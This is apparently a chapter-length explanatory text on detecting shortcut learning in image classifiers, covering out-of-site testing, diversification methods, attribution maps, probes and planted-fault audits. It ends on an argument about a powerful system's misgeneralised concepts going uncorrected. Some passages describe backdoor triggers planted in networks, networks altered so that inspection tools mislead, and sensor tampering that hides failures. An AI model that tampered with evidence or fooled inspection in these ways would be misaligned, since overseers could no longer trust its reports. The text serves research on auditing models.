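Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a convolutional network to recognise pneumonia using X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai, or both. They then tested each version on patients from the same source or sources, none of whose X-rays had been used in training, and on the patients from Indiana.

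They measured performance by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the network scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training images | AUC, new patients from the same source | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 |

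The network trained on both sources was hardly better than the networks trained on one source at recognising pneumonia within either hospital. Zech and colleagues found that it scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's patients and 0.733 on the NIH's. It looks much the best only when the two sets of patients are combined, which raises its score to 0.931.

The difference came from how common the disease was. According to the labels, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH. If one X-ray with pneumonia and one without it are drawn at random from the combined collections, the first will be from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH about 73% of the time. A rule that scores every Mount Sinai patient higher, whatever the X-ray shows, ranks all those pairs correctly. In another 25% of pairs, both X-rays come from the same hospital, and the rule gets half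 of these right by chance, for a total of about 86%. Zech and colleagues tried this rule after outside reviewers had read their analysis, and its AUC on the test patients was 0.861.

A network can use the rule only if it can tell where an X-ray was taken. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to do this, and it correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. Maps of the regions that influenced its answers highlighted the markers radiographers use to label the left and right sides of the body.

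The pneumonia network could therefore have used the hospital as a cue. To test whether it did, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new patients from the training hospitals. When one hospital's rate was roughly ten times the other's, the network scored higher on new patients from those hospitals, but not in Indiana. Little else differed between the training sets, so this is strong evidence that the network had learned to use the hospital.

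### What a test at another hospital can miss

Neither of the networks trained on a single source did significantly worse in Indiana, but this is weak evidence that they work as well there, because only 39 of the 3,807 Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia. The NIH network's true AUC in Indiana could plausibly be anywhere from 0.64 to 0.81. When the researchers tested the two networks on each other's hospitals, where there were many more cases, both did significantly worse. The NIH network's AUC fell from 0.750 to 0.695, and the Mount Sinai network's fell from 0.802 to 0.717.

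A fall in accuracy doesn't always mean that the model has used a shortcut, because the images may have been labelled differently. In Zech and colleagues' study, people labelled the Indiana X-rays after reading doctors' reports, while software extracted the labels from reports at the other two sites. In a clearer example, *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia using X-ray images* reports the same classification experiments on children's X-rays from two Chinese hospitals. The networks did worse on the second set, especially at telling viral from bacterial pneumonia. But the second hospital based its diagnoses on clinical signs and tests for the germ as well as on the X-ray, so its labels may have been harder to predict from the image alone.

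A shortcut can also work equally well at every hospital. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a chest X-ray collection in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin drain in the chest to treat it. A classifier can learn to look for the drain, and then it does worse on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. Doctors elsewhere use drains too, so X-rays from another hospital might not reveal the problem. Testing at another site works for cues that vary between sites, such as markers on the film or, in another case that Delzer and Bender describe, the way a laboratory stains tissue samples to look for cancer. A tester would have to compare the classifier's performance on treated and untreated patients to find out that it relies on the drain.

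### Two ways to read a happy face

These tests each examine one trained model. A tester can instead train several models that agree on the labelled images but disagree on others, then have a person say which is right. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Aligned AI, has promoted this idea as part of what he calls concept extrapolation. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) defines the term as safely extending a concept from one context to a more general one.

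Aligned AI published a small benchmark, HappyFaces, to illustrate the problem. Every labelled picture shows either a smiling face with the word "HAPPY" written across it or an unsmiling face with the word "SAD". A classifier can fit these labels perfectly using either the expression or the word. A second, unlabelled set includes some smiling faces marked "SAD" and some unsmiling faces marked "HAPPY". The task is to use both sets to produce two classifiers, one based on the expression and the other on the word.

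The designers might have wanted a program that recognises emotions or one that extracts text, and the labelled pictures don't show which. Once both classifiers exist, asking a person how to label a smiling face marked "SAD" is enough to decide between them.

The benchmark scores a pair of classifiers by averaging their accuracy over all four combinations of face and caption. If both rely on the caption, they get 100% on captions and 50% on expressions, for an average of 75%. Only a score above 75% is evidence that the pair has separated the two concepts.

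Training the same network twice from different starting points is unlikely to help, because both copies will tend to rely on the easier cue. Lee and colleagues tested this on a version of Waterbirds in which every labelled waterbird was over water and every labelled landbird over land. The better of two networks trained in the ordinary way got 36.0% right in its worst group, compared with 82.4% for their own method, DivDis.

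### How DivDis separates the readings

DivDis uses one network with two or more "heads", small final stages that each give their own answer from a shared representation. All the heads train on the labelled pictures in the usual way. They also process the unlabelled pictures, and a penalty applies when one head's answers there can be predicted from another's. The penalty is the mutual information between the two sets of answers:

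Σ p(a, b) ln[ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

p(a, b) is the share of unlabelled pictures on which the first head outputs a and the second outputs b, and p(a) and p(b) are the shares for each head alone. The sum runs over all combinations of "happy" and "sad". It is zero when one head's output gives no information about the other's.

Suppose there are 1,000 unlabelled pictures, with 250 of each combination of face and caption. The table gives the penalty for three pairs of heads.

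| First head | Second head | Pictures on which they agree | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes by the caption | Goes by the caption | 1,000 | 0.69 |
| Goes by the caption | Goes by the expression | 500 | 0 |
| Goes by the caption | Gives the opposite answer | 0 | 0.69 |

The last row shows why Lee and colleagues chose this penalty instead of rewarding disagreement. A head that reverses every answer on the unlabelled pictures disagrees as much as possible, but it still depends entirely on the caption. A second, optional penalty keeps each head's overall shares of "happy" and "sad" near expected values, because a head that always outputs "sad" would also have zero mutual information.

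After training, DivDis ranks the unlabelled pictures by how strongly the heads disagree, and a person labels the top ones. The head that gets the most of these right becomes the classifier. Labelling random pictures also works, but most of the labels don't help choose a head if few pictures distinguish the two readings. If one picture in ten does, it takes 22 random labels to have a 90% chance of including at least one such picture.

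Aligned AI demonstrated the human part of this process by recreating an old, probably untrue story about a military tank detector that learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks. In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman trained a classifier on pictures of tanks on bright days and empty forests on dark days. As expected, the classifier relied on brightness and failed on new pictures. Their software then found a second classifier that also fitted the labels. The two pictures on which the classifiers disagreed most were enough for a person to see which feature each one used. The demonstration has no accuracy figures, so it doesn't show how often the method works.

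Lee and colleagues measured how many labels their method, DivDis, needs. On the versions of Waterbirds and CelebA where the shortcut perfectly matches the label, DivDis with four labels from the new images did better than two other methods with 128. They also tested DivDis on detecting tumours in a large collection of tissue images, using unlabelled images from a hospital that had supplied none of the labelled ones. DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy on images from a new hospital, compared with 86.7% for the best of the five other methods for using unlabelled images.

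DivDis was not always the best choice, and its advantage is clearest when developers have no group labels. On the ordinary version of CelebA, it classified 55.0% of images correctly in its worst group, whether or not developers could use group labels to choose its settings. An older method, which trains again with extra weight on the images that a first model got wrong, reached 81.1% with those labels and 40.6% without them.

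### When few of the new pictures separate the readings

The mutual information penalty works as intended if captions and expressions are unrelated in the unlabelled pictures. Suppose they match in 900 of the 1,000 pictures, with 450 of each matching kind and 50 of each conflicting kind. The pair of heads we want then has a penalty of 0.37, because the caption usually matches the expression. To bring the penalty to zero while each head still predicts "happy" half the time, the heads would have to disagree on 500 pictures. Only 100 pictures conflict, so at least 400 of the disagreements would be on pictures where the face and the caption match, and one head would be wrong about each of them. Training on the labelled pictures counteracts this pressure to disagree, and the resulting compromise may match neither concept.

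D-BAT, a related method by Pagliardini and colleagues, rewards disagreement between models on every unlabelled picture, so it works best when the face and the caption conflict in all of them.

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tested DivDis and D-BAT on pictures that join a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. In the labelled pictures, a 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck. The researchers varied how often this pairing held in the unlabelled pictures. DivDis did best when digit and vehicle were unrelated, and D-BAT did best when the pairing was always reversed. Each method lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy when the mix was not the one that suited it best.

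The newest version from Armstrong's group, ACE, tries to avoid this by training the heads to disagree only where the disagreement seems real. The user sets a minimum share of unlabelled pictures that separate the concepts, say 10%. ACE then estimates, for each picture, how likely the heads are to give opposite answers. If one head gives "happy" a probability of 0.7 and the other 0.4, the chance that the first predicts "happy" and the second "sad" is 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42. For an ordinary smiling face marked "HAPPY", where both heads give 0.95, it is less than 0.05. Out of 1,000 pictures, ACE picks the 50 most likely in each direction and trains the heads to disagree confidently about those 100, but not about the other 900. It repeats the selection during training, so a small initial difference between the heads can grow into two separate concepts.

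Daniels and colleagues compared the three methods on six sets of images or text, in which between 10% and 100% of the unlabelled examples separated the concepts. With its limit at 10%, ACE did best when the true share was 10% and got worse as the share rose. With its limit at 50%, it did best when the share was 50% or more and poorly below that. ACE can therefore handle cases the older methods can't, but the user has to know roughly how common such examples are. The researchers suggest estimating this from how the loss changes as the limit rises. Their results looked promising, but they had used the true answers to help choose the cut-off used in the estimate.

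On the ordinary Waterbirds benchmark, ACE with the higher limit got 70.9% right in its worst group and DivDis got 67.7%. This difference isn't meaningful, because the DivDis figure varied by about 8 points between runs. Aligned AI paid for part of the study and ACE has a patent pending, which is another reason to want an independent test. The researchers also used labelled test images to decide which head stood for which concept, so the results leave out any mistakes a person might make when choosing.

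### Disagreement about the wrong thing

Disagreement alone doesn't lead to human concepts, because a flexible enough network can fit the labelled pictures and give any answers on the rest. With 100 unlabelled pictures and two classes, there are about 10³⁰ possible sets of answers. Benoit and colleagues prove that a large collection of classifiers may contain none that does better than guessing, even if every pair disagrees on at least half the pictures. When these methods find the expression and the caption, they do so because the network already tends to pick up such features.

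The choice of network should therefore matter a great deal, and Benoit and colleagues found that it does. On Waterbirds and on a set of pictures of household and office items, switching from the best network to the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points. No network was best on both, and ImageNet scores were a poor predictor of how well a network would do. Adding more heads didn't make up for a worse network. With D-BAT's second-best network on Waterbirds, accuracy in the worst group was 57.1% whether it used two, three, four or five heads.

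The best network also depended on the unlabelled images. The researchers built two unlabelled sets to go with the same labelled one. With the first, a simple fully connected network reached 89.2% and a convolutional network 56.7%, not much better than chance. With the second, the simple network fell to 55.4% and the convolutional one rose to 77.0%. A developer can't assume that a combination that works well on one problem will work on the next.

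Even when a head separates the caption from the expression in HappyFaces, it may not be reading the caption. "HAPPY" is a longer word than "SAD", so the head could be using the caption's width. No picture in the set would reveal this, because the unlabelled pictures use the same two words. The head would appear to read captions perfectly until it was tested on a face marked "MISERABLE" and classified it as happy. Daniels and colleagues warn of a related problem, that heads can learn to disagree using features unrelated to the intended concept, as long as they still fit the labels.

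The method also fails if the person can't tell which answer is right. The designers can judge a smiling face marked "SAD" just by knowing what they wanted, but for an X-ray they may need to test the patient further. In the earlier example of the guarded diamond, where someone makes the diamond look safe when it isn't, a person looking at the evidence would choose the wrong head.

Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on a text-based version of the diamond problem. The sensors were trustworthy in the labelled examples, but about 10% of the apparent successes in the unlabelled examples were fake. Tampering only makes failures look like successes, so when the heads disagree, the one that predicts failure is right and nobody has to judge the case. ACE separated real successes from fake ones almost as well as the best specialised method on this problem, but not on a second one based on stories. Resolving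 disagreements this way depends on knowing in advance which kind of error to expect, which is rarely possible for visual categories.

### Finding the rare pictures

These methods need unlabelled pictures from where the model will be used, and some of those pictures must show one concept without the other. If every smiling face in them has the word "HAPPY" on it, no penalty can reveal that the heads should differ. Such pictures may not exist before a system is in use. Developers could collect them in advance, or release the system to a few users first and look for disagreements there.

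Developers could also generate unlabelled images. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers trained diffusion models only on images where several features, such as colour and shape, always went together. They then generated about 100,000 new images and used them, unfiltered, in place of real unlabelled ones. The method relies on the generator sometimes combining features in ways its training images did not, such as giving a familiar shape a colour it never had, so a generator that copied the training distribution perfectly would not help.

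Where real pictures are available, searching for disagreement could help testers find rare situations that ordinary testing misses. A tester who labels 10,000 random images has a 37% chance of missing a situation that occurs once in 10,000. Unlabelled images are much cheaper, and a million of them would contain about 100 cases of it. If the heads disagreed mainly about those cases, a person could find the problem by looking at a handful of pictures. No one has shown that the methods work for anything so rare. In every mix that Daniels and colleagues compared, at least one in ten unlabelled examples separated the concepts.

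## Examining the criteria inside the model

If every cow in a tester's collection of photographs stands on grass, counting a classifier's mistakes can't reveal whether it relies only on the grass. But a tester who has the model can examine all the pixels and numbers it uses to compute its answer. An ordinary photograph of a cow on grass may then be enough to find out which part of the image the classifier used.

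It is easy to confuse what a representation contains with what the model uses. Suppose a representation has only two numbers, s for a cow-like shape and g for grass. One classifier computes its cow score as 3s and another as s + 2g. Both give an ordinary cow picture with s = 1 and g = 1 a score of 3. Examining the representation will reveal grass information in both cases but cannot show which classifier uses it. An intervention can. Setting g to 0 leaves the first score at 3 and lowers the second to 1, so only the second classifier uses grass.

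Stojnić and colleagues provided the same two kinds of evidence about camera traces. Reading the traces from the representation showed that they were present, and changing the images' compression showed that some networks used them.

### Maps of the pixels behind an answer

An attribution map gives each pixel a number for how much it contributed to a score. Delzer and Bender describe a standard way to make one, layer-wise relevance propagation. The method divides the final score among the numbers in the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed. It then divides each share the same way, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels.

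Suppose the cow score is 10, and two numbers in the last layer contributed 6 and 4. If the first number got five sixths of its value from background pixels and the second got a quarter, the background receives 5 + 1 = 6 and the animal receives 1 + 3 = 4. The shares always add up to the original score. The map would show the tester that more than half of the cow score came from the field behind the animal.

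The best-known discovery from such maps involves horses. The organisers of PASCAL VOC, an image recognition contest, had collected photographs automatically from the website Flickr, where many of the horse pictures carried a copyright mark. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, showed that a classifier was recognising horses by the mark. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers and participants had overlooked the marks for many years, although a map of a single test picture could expose the fault. Accuracy gave no warning because the test pictures had the same marks. (The name "Clever Hans" comes from a real horse that was a sensation around 1900 because it supposedly could count. It was responding to other signals.)

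A bright spot over the copyright mark on a map is strong reason to suspect that the classifier relies on the mark. To settle the question, a tester can erase the mark from pictures of horses and paste it onto pictures of something else. If the classifier answers "horse" when the mark is present and not when it is absent, it uses the mark.

Each map describes only one picture, though. A classifier that relies on the mark may have to use the animal's shape when there is no mark, and the maps for those pictures will look fine. Lapuschkin and colleagues addressed this with spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which compares the maps of many pictures and groups similar ones. In a demonstration by Delzer and Bender, half of the handwritten zeros in a training set were red and all the other digits were white. The maps for the zeros fell into two clusters, one for zeros that the network recognised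 by colour and one for those it recognised by shape. A person still has to look at the clusters and decide what each one means.

Saliency maps reveal a shortcut best when it occupies its own part of the picture. If a classifier depends on a colour cast over the whole photograph, the map may highlight the cow, because the cast affects the cow's pixels too. Compression artifacts would be at least as hard to detect with a map.

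One way to test whether a model uses a highlighted region is to cover it up, but the results can be hard to interpret. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, tried this on five datasets with two kinds of network. To estimate which regions supported the task and which supported the shortcut, they compared each model's maps with those of two others, one trained on balanced data and one trained to recognise the suspected shortcut attribute, such as a patient's sex. Masking an eighth of the picture in the task regions lowered accuracy more than masking random regions in nine of the ten combinations. Masking the shortcut regions often left accuracy unchanged or improved it, but the gap between the best and worst groups did not reliably shrink, and on Waterbirds it grew.

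The researchers warn that masking part of a picture makes it unusual, so the model may change its answer because of the mask itself. Replacing the grass with sand is a cleaner intervention than covering it with a blank patch. Their method also requires labels for the suspected attribute, so it can show where a shortcut appears only if someone has already thought of that shortcut.

### Probes for a named concept

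If a tester can name the suspected cue but can't point to it in the picture, a probe may help. The tester collects images with and without the cue, then fits a simple classifier to separate the model's representations of the two sets. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept activation vector, v. If the classifier does well on new images, the representations contain information about the cue.

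A first indication of use is how fast the model's score rises as the representation moves in that direction:

∇score · v

In the two-number example, the grass direction is (0, 1). The classifier that computes 3s has a sensitivity of 0 in this direction, and the one that computes s + 2g has a sensitivity of 2, even though a probe for grass works equally well on both. But sensitivity covers only very small movements, and a network may respond differently to larger ones.

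The direction can easily point towards something other than the cue. Delzer and Bender describe a version of v that is less sensitive to noise. It is the covariance between the representation and a yes-or-no label for the cue, divided by the variance of that label, which equals the average representation of images with the cue minus the average of those without it. If nearly all the pictures with a copyright mark show horses, this difference will point partly towards "horse". Comparing only marked and unmarked pictures of horses avoids most of this problem.

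A stronger test of use removes the concept from the representation and checks whether the answer changes. If v has length 1 and z is the average representation of images without the cue, the tester replaces a representation a by

a′ = a − (v · a)v + (v · z)v.

This sets the amount of the concept to its usual level in pictures that lack it, and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. The test is reliable only if v captures the concept accurately. Suppose the probe for grass returns (0.6, 0.8), which includes some shape, and z is zero. The representation (1, 1) becomes (0.16, −0.12), and the output of the classifier that computes 3s drops from 3 to 0.48, even though the classifier doesn't use grass. Editing the photograph doesn't depend on v, so it's a useful check when an edit is possible.

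### Splitting a representation into features

A probe can't find a cue that nobody has named. Decomposition methods instead look for directions that recur in a model's representations, and leave the naming until afterwards. They approximate each representation as a sum

a ≈ u₁w₁ + u₂w₂ + … + u_K w_K,

where each w is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each u is how strongly that feature appears in the image. To name a feature, a person looks at the pictures or parts of pictures with the highest u and guesses what they have in common.

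Researchers look at directions in the representation instead of its individual numbers because one number often responds to several unrelated things. Superposition makes this unavoidable, because there are more features than numbers. To separate the features, a sparse autoencoder learns a very large set of them but allows only a few to be active at once. Training adjusts the features so that the active ones reproduce the original numbers as closely as possible. For most models in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), the sparse autoencoder had 7,680 features, ten for each number in the representation, and at most 38 could be active for any small patch of an image.

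Again, finding a feature that people would call "grass" shows only that the information is present. To test whether the model uses it, the tester subtracts the feature's component, u_k w_k, from the representation. If the last stage computes the cow score as a weighted sum with weights c, the score falls by exactly u_k(c · w_k). If c · w_k is zero, a grass feature could be strong in every picture of a cow and still contribute nothing to the score. The features also add up only approximately to the representation, so a criterion could lie partly in what they leave out.

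Researchers have used decomposition to find faults in widely used models. In 2023 Yannic Neuhaus and colleagues, in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, split up the final layer of an ImageNet classifier and had people look at what the strongest components of each class responded to. One component for "hummingbird" responded to bird feeders. They then collected pictures that contained only the suspicious feature, such as feeders without birds, and classifiers still predicted the associated class. This is good evidence that the classifiers use these features, because the feeder was enough by itself and the pictures were real photographs, with no masks or edits that could confuse the network.

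Models trained without labels have similar faults. They have no class score to trace back to the pixels, but a tester can instead trace another quantity, such as the model's measure of similarity between two images. In 2025 Jacob Kauffmann and colleagues reported in *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* that such faults are widespread in models that learn representations or detect anomalies. On medical and industrial images, systems that relied on these models lost accuracy when the data changed in plausible ways. Developers build many classifiers on the same representation, so a fault in it can spread to them, and careful labelling for one classifier may not remove it.

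### Working without group labels

Most methods for repairing a shortcut need someone to label the pictures that contain it. Several papers from 2026 try to do without these group labels. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant here because its method looks for the criterion first and does not change the model's weights.

It splits the representation into about ten features per class, then calculates which small change to the representation (not to the weights) would do most to correct each of the model's mistakes. If the model recognises landbirds by forest, correcting a landbird over water that it called a waterbird should add the forest feature, and correcting a waterbird in a forest that it called a landbird should remove that feature. Features of the bird itself should change less consistently, since the misclassified landbird already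 had them.

Each feature's score is the average of the share of missed landbirds for which the correction switches the feature on and the share of false landbirds for which it switches the feature off. Cases that go the other way lower the score. If the forest feature switches on in 30 of 40 missed landbirds and off in 12 of 20 false ones, its score is (0.75 + 0.60)/2, or about 0.68. The researchers treat features that score above 0.55 as suspect and subtract them whenever the model processes a new image.

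On Waterbirds, removing the suspect features raised accuracy in the worst group from 45.9% to 63.8%. Removing the same number of random features gave 43.7%, so the improvement depended on which features the method chose. An automatic labelling program described the suspect landbird features with words like "bamboo" and the waterbird ones with words like "wave" and "sea".

The results on CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the known shortcut was gender, are harder to interpret. Worst-group accuracy rose from 43.4% to 53.8%, compared with 45.4% for random removal, whose results varied a great deal between runs. No single suspect feature matched gender closely. They seemed to show things like hair length, lips and eye make-up, each of which carries a little information about gender.

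The method also failed with coloured digits. It usually found the colour features, but removing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 15.0% in one version of the test. Removing features at random lowered it further, to 4.6%. Vitry and colleagues think the colour features also carried information about shape, like the tilted grass direction above. So correctly identifying a bad criterion doesn't guarantee that one can remove it without lowering accuracy. The method also never found the grey cue for the digit nine, perhaps because the network treated grey as the default and didn't encode it strongly.

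A more basic limitation is that the method relies on the model's mistakes. If the tester's pictures include no cows on beaches, the model may make too few informative errors for the grass feature to get a high score. The decomposition could still find a feature for grass, but a person would have to notice and test it.

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) finds the rare pictures differently, by applying one fixed alteration to every training image and recording whether the trained model's answer changes. On Waterbirds, this separated pictures with the usual pairing of bird and background from those without it. Using the result to rebalance training raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%. True group labels raised it to 85.8%, so the method achieved about four fifths of that improvement. It is a better repair than subtracting features but reveals less about what the shortcut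 is. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the uncorrected models started more than 11 points apart.

Counterfactual explanations come closest to finding a model's criterion without already having a picture that exposes it. A program starts with a photograph of an unsmiling person and makes the smallest realistic change that leads the model to classify it as "smiling". If the person in the new picture smiles, the model's criterion is probably sound on this point. If the mouth stays the same and a watermark in the corner gets darker, the model uses the watermark. The method itself includes the intervention, since changing the watermark changed the classification. A generative model keeps the pictures realistic, because otherwise the search would produce adversarial examples.

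Delzer and Bender tested a repair method based on this idea, counterfactual knowledge distillation. A judge decides whether each altered picture's class has really changed. Pictures whose class hasn't changed go into the training set with their original label, so the model trains on unsmiling people with dark watermarks. The table gives worst-group accuracy before and after each method. In the "two rare groups" versions, only 2% of the pictures in each class contradicted the shortcut, and in the "one rare group" version this was true of one class.

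| Method and task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting suspect features: Waterbirds | 45.9% | 63.8% |
| Subtracting suspect features: blond hair (CelebA) | 43.4% | 53.8% |
| Rebalancing by sensitivity to an alteration: Waterbirds | 57.3% | 80.8% |
| Counterfactuals: smiling, with watermark (CelebA), two rare groups | 7.3% | 51.2% |
| Counterfactuals: blond hair (CelebA), two rare groups | 38.2% | 52.1% |
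| Counterfactuals: tumours in tissue, two rare groups | 9.2% | 45.9% |
| Counterfactuals: tumours in tissue, one rare group | 42.1% | 36.2% |
| Counterfactuals: maturity of ovarian follicles | 48.1% | 66.7% |

The counterfactual method had the best average accuracy across groups in six of nine tests, ahead of methods that used true group labels. But a classifier trained on balanced data, which did not use the shortcut, judged the pictures in place of a human expert. In practice, people would have to judge several pictures for every training image, and might do it less reliably. Bender helped develop the method, so an independent test would be useful.

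Claims that a method needs no group labels also need checking. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) points out that several well-known methods train without group labels but still use them for validation, usually to choose settings. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) puts such methods in a separate category, between those that use group labels throughout and those that use none. The distinction matters in practice because, without group labels for choosing settings, the older retraining method in Lee and colleagues' CelebA tests lost about half its worst-group accuracy.

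### Inspecting models with planted faults

Researchers can't tell from success stories how many faults the same tools have missed. To measure that, they give a model a known fault and see whether the tools, or people using them, can find it.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Julius Adebayo and colleagues trained models that demonstrably relied on an added signal, then tested whether attribution maps, concept probes and a method that ranks training images by their influence on an answer could detect it. The tools were ineffective when the user didn't already know what the signal was, especially if it was something like a blurred background. The maps could also suggest that a model relied on a signal when it didn't. This is a serious problem because people inspecting a model usually don't know which signal to look for.

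In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Stephen Casper and colleagues planted a different kind of fault. They trained an ImageNet network to give a chosen wrong answer whenever a certain trigger, such as a small patch, appeared in the picture. They then gave 16 attribution tools images that contained the trigger. A real inspector probably wouldn't have such images, but even with them the tools often failed to highlight the trigger. The team also tested seven methods that don't need these images and instead generate pictures of what a network responds to, with mixed success.

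Generated pictures can be misleading. The unit described earlier, whose picture looked like a dog's head, responded mainly to the texture of fur. In *Don't trust your eyes*, also from 2023, Robert Geirhos and a different group of colleagues showed that the problem can be much worse by altering networks so that the pictures showed whatever the researchers wanted, while the networks' behaviour on ordinary photographs stayed the same. This is possible because a generated picture looks unlike any photograph, so a network can process the two separately. The researchers found signs that unaltered networks also process them separately to some extent.

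Delzer and Bender's 2026 study also amounts to a planted-fault test of SpRAy, the method that groups attribution maps. They built eight training sets with a very strong shortcut, each from 1,000 images, and tried to use the groups of maps to label which images contained the shortcut, getting usable labels for four of the eight sets. The labels were almost perfect when the shortcut was background brightness in simple artificial pictures, but they got no usable labels when it was gender.

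The watermark result is surprising because SpRAy's original success was finding a watermark. In one of the two sets with a watermark, SpRAy assigned 30 images to a rare group that had 10 members, and only 20% of those 30 belonged there. In the other set, it produced no usable labels. The task was harder than finding a copyright mark because every picture had a watermark and only its darkness varied. Clustering is also difficult when a rare group has only ten pictures.

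The researchers knew what they had planted, which an ordinary inspector would not. They also tried many settings and drew most of the clusters by hand after automatic clustering had nearly always failed. They doubt that someone without their knowledge could have got the same results.

When SpRAy missed the planted shortcut, it sometimes found other cues that nobody had planted. In one set of tissue images, it grouped pictures by a black bar that covered part of the image and happened to appear in only one class. In the blond-hair sets, it often grouped faces by background colour. The networks may have used these cues. An inspector who found and fixed the black bar might reasonably think the job was done, even though the planted shortcut was still in place.

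### Whether people understand the features

Even a perfect decomposition is little use if people misread the features. Colin and colleagues tested how well people understand the features of six vision models, two trained with category labels and four general-purpose "foundation" models (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP). For each feature, participants saw a generated picture, nine photographs that strongly activated it and maps of where it was active. Some then clicked where they thought the feature would appear in a new photograph, and others described it in words. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

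Colin and colleagues first found a flaw in the test used in earlier studies. People saw images that strongly activated a feature and images that hardly did, then chose which of two new images would activate it. The researchers replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the range. People should then have had to guess, but they were still right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. They could apparently get some answers by working out what the feature was not. In the older study, the ResNet scored higher, 83% to 80%, but the transformer comes out ahead when the scores are measured against these baselines.

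In the new clicking test, where chance is 50, the larger of the two label-trained models scored 86. The foundation models, all of about the same size, scored between 71 and 80. Participants also agreed more closely when describing the same feature of the label-trained model. This may be because the researchers picked the features that mattered most for ImageNet classes, which may suit a model trained to name categories.

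People's confidence was a poor guide, since they felt surest about the features of DINOv2, which came last in both the clicking test and agreement between descriptions. A tester could confidently call a DINOv2 feature "legs" and be wrong, and the inspection report would then describe a sensible criterion that the model doesn't have.

Models that performed better on standard tasks didn't have more understandable features. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the clicking score was −0.48, which wasn't statistically significant. Colin and colleagues conclude that capability and interpretability are unrelated, but six models are too few to establish that. A correlation across six models has to be above roughly 0.8 in size to be statistically significant, so the data are also compatible with more capable models being moderately harder to understand. The data do rule out fairly well the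 expectation that features automatically become clear to people as models improve.

Two other properties did correlate with understandable features: how tightly a feature's activity was concentrated in one part of the picture, and agreement with people's odd-one-out choices on THINGS. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, scored 79.6 in the clicking test, against 71 for DINOv2. These correlations also rest on six models, but they suggest that training a model on human similarity judgments might make it easier to inspect as well.

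### How much a clean result should reassure

A fault suggested by an inspection is easy to check. If a map highlights the grass in pictures of cows, testers can show the model cows on sand, and its answers will settle whether it relies on grass even if the map was unreliable. An inspection that finds nothing offers no such follow-up test, so its value depends on how often the inspectors find faults that exist.

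Suppose 40 of every 100 models of some kind have a serious shortcut, and inspectors raise no false alarms because they confirm each suspicion with an intervention. If they find half of the shortcuts, they reject 20 models and pass 80, of which 20 are faulty. A model that passes therefore has a 25% risk of being faulty, compared with 40% before inspection. If the inspectors find 90% of the shortcuts, that risk falls to about 6%, and if they find only 20%, it is about 35%.

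Researchers who knew the answer got four usable results out of eight, which suggests that the lower figures are more realistic for subtle shortcuts and very rare exceptions. The chance of finding a visible mark in a fixed corner of the picture should be much higher. Some faults wouldn't show up in a list of features at all. Gilmer and colleagues' simple network for the two spheres used exactly the right quantities but gave them the wrong weights, so an inspector who checked only which quantities it used would have approved it.

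Developers can estimate how often inspection would find faults in their own models. They can train several copies of a model with planted shortcuts of the kinds they worry about, mix them with ordinary copies, and give them all to inspectors who don't know which is which. The share of planted faults the inspectors find is probably an upper limit on the share of real faults they would find, since people tend to plant faults they can imagine. The estimate also applies only to faults of the same kind, so a good record at finding copyright marks would be little evidence that inspectors can find compression traces.

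## How close a match is close enough

If a photo album files a cow on a beach under "boats", hardly anyone will mind. If a machine that feeds the animals on a farm makes the same mistake, part of the herd could starve. How much mismatch people can tolerate depends on what a system does with its categories, and some alignment researchers argue that a powerful enough system leaves almost no room for error. Their argument has four premises:

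1. Concepts that a machine learns from examples depart from human concepts on cases unlike those examples.
2. A system that searches widely for options, or that changes the world, will reach such cases.
3. What the system prefers in those cases will be bad by human standards.
4. Nobody will correct the error in time.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, should give the conclusion about a 41% chance. At 95% each, the conclusion's chance is about 81%. A good objection to a single premise can therefore weaken the argument a lot, though a system could still cause harm in a way the argument leaves out.

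### Can training remove the squiggles?

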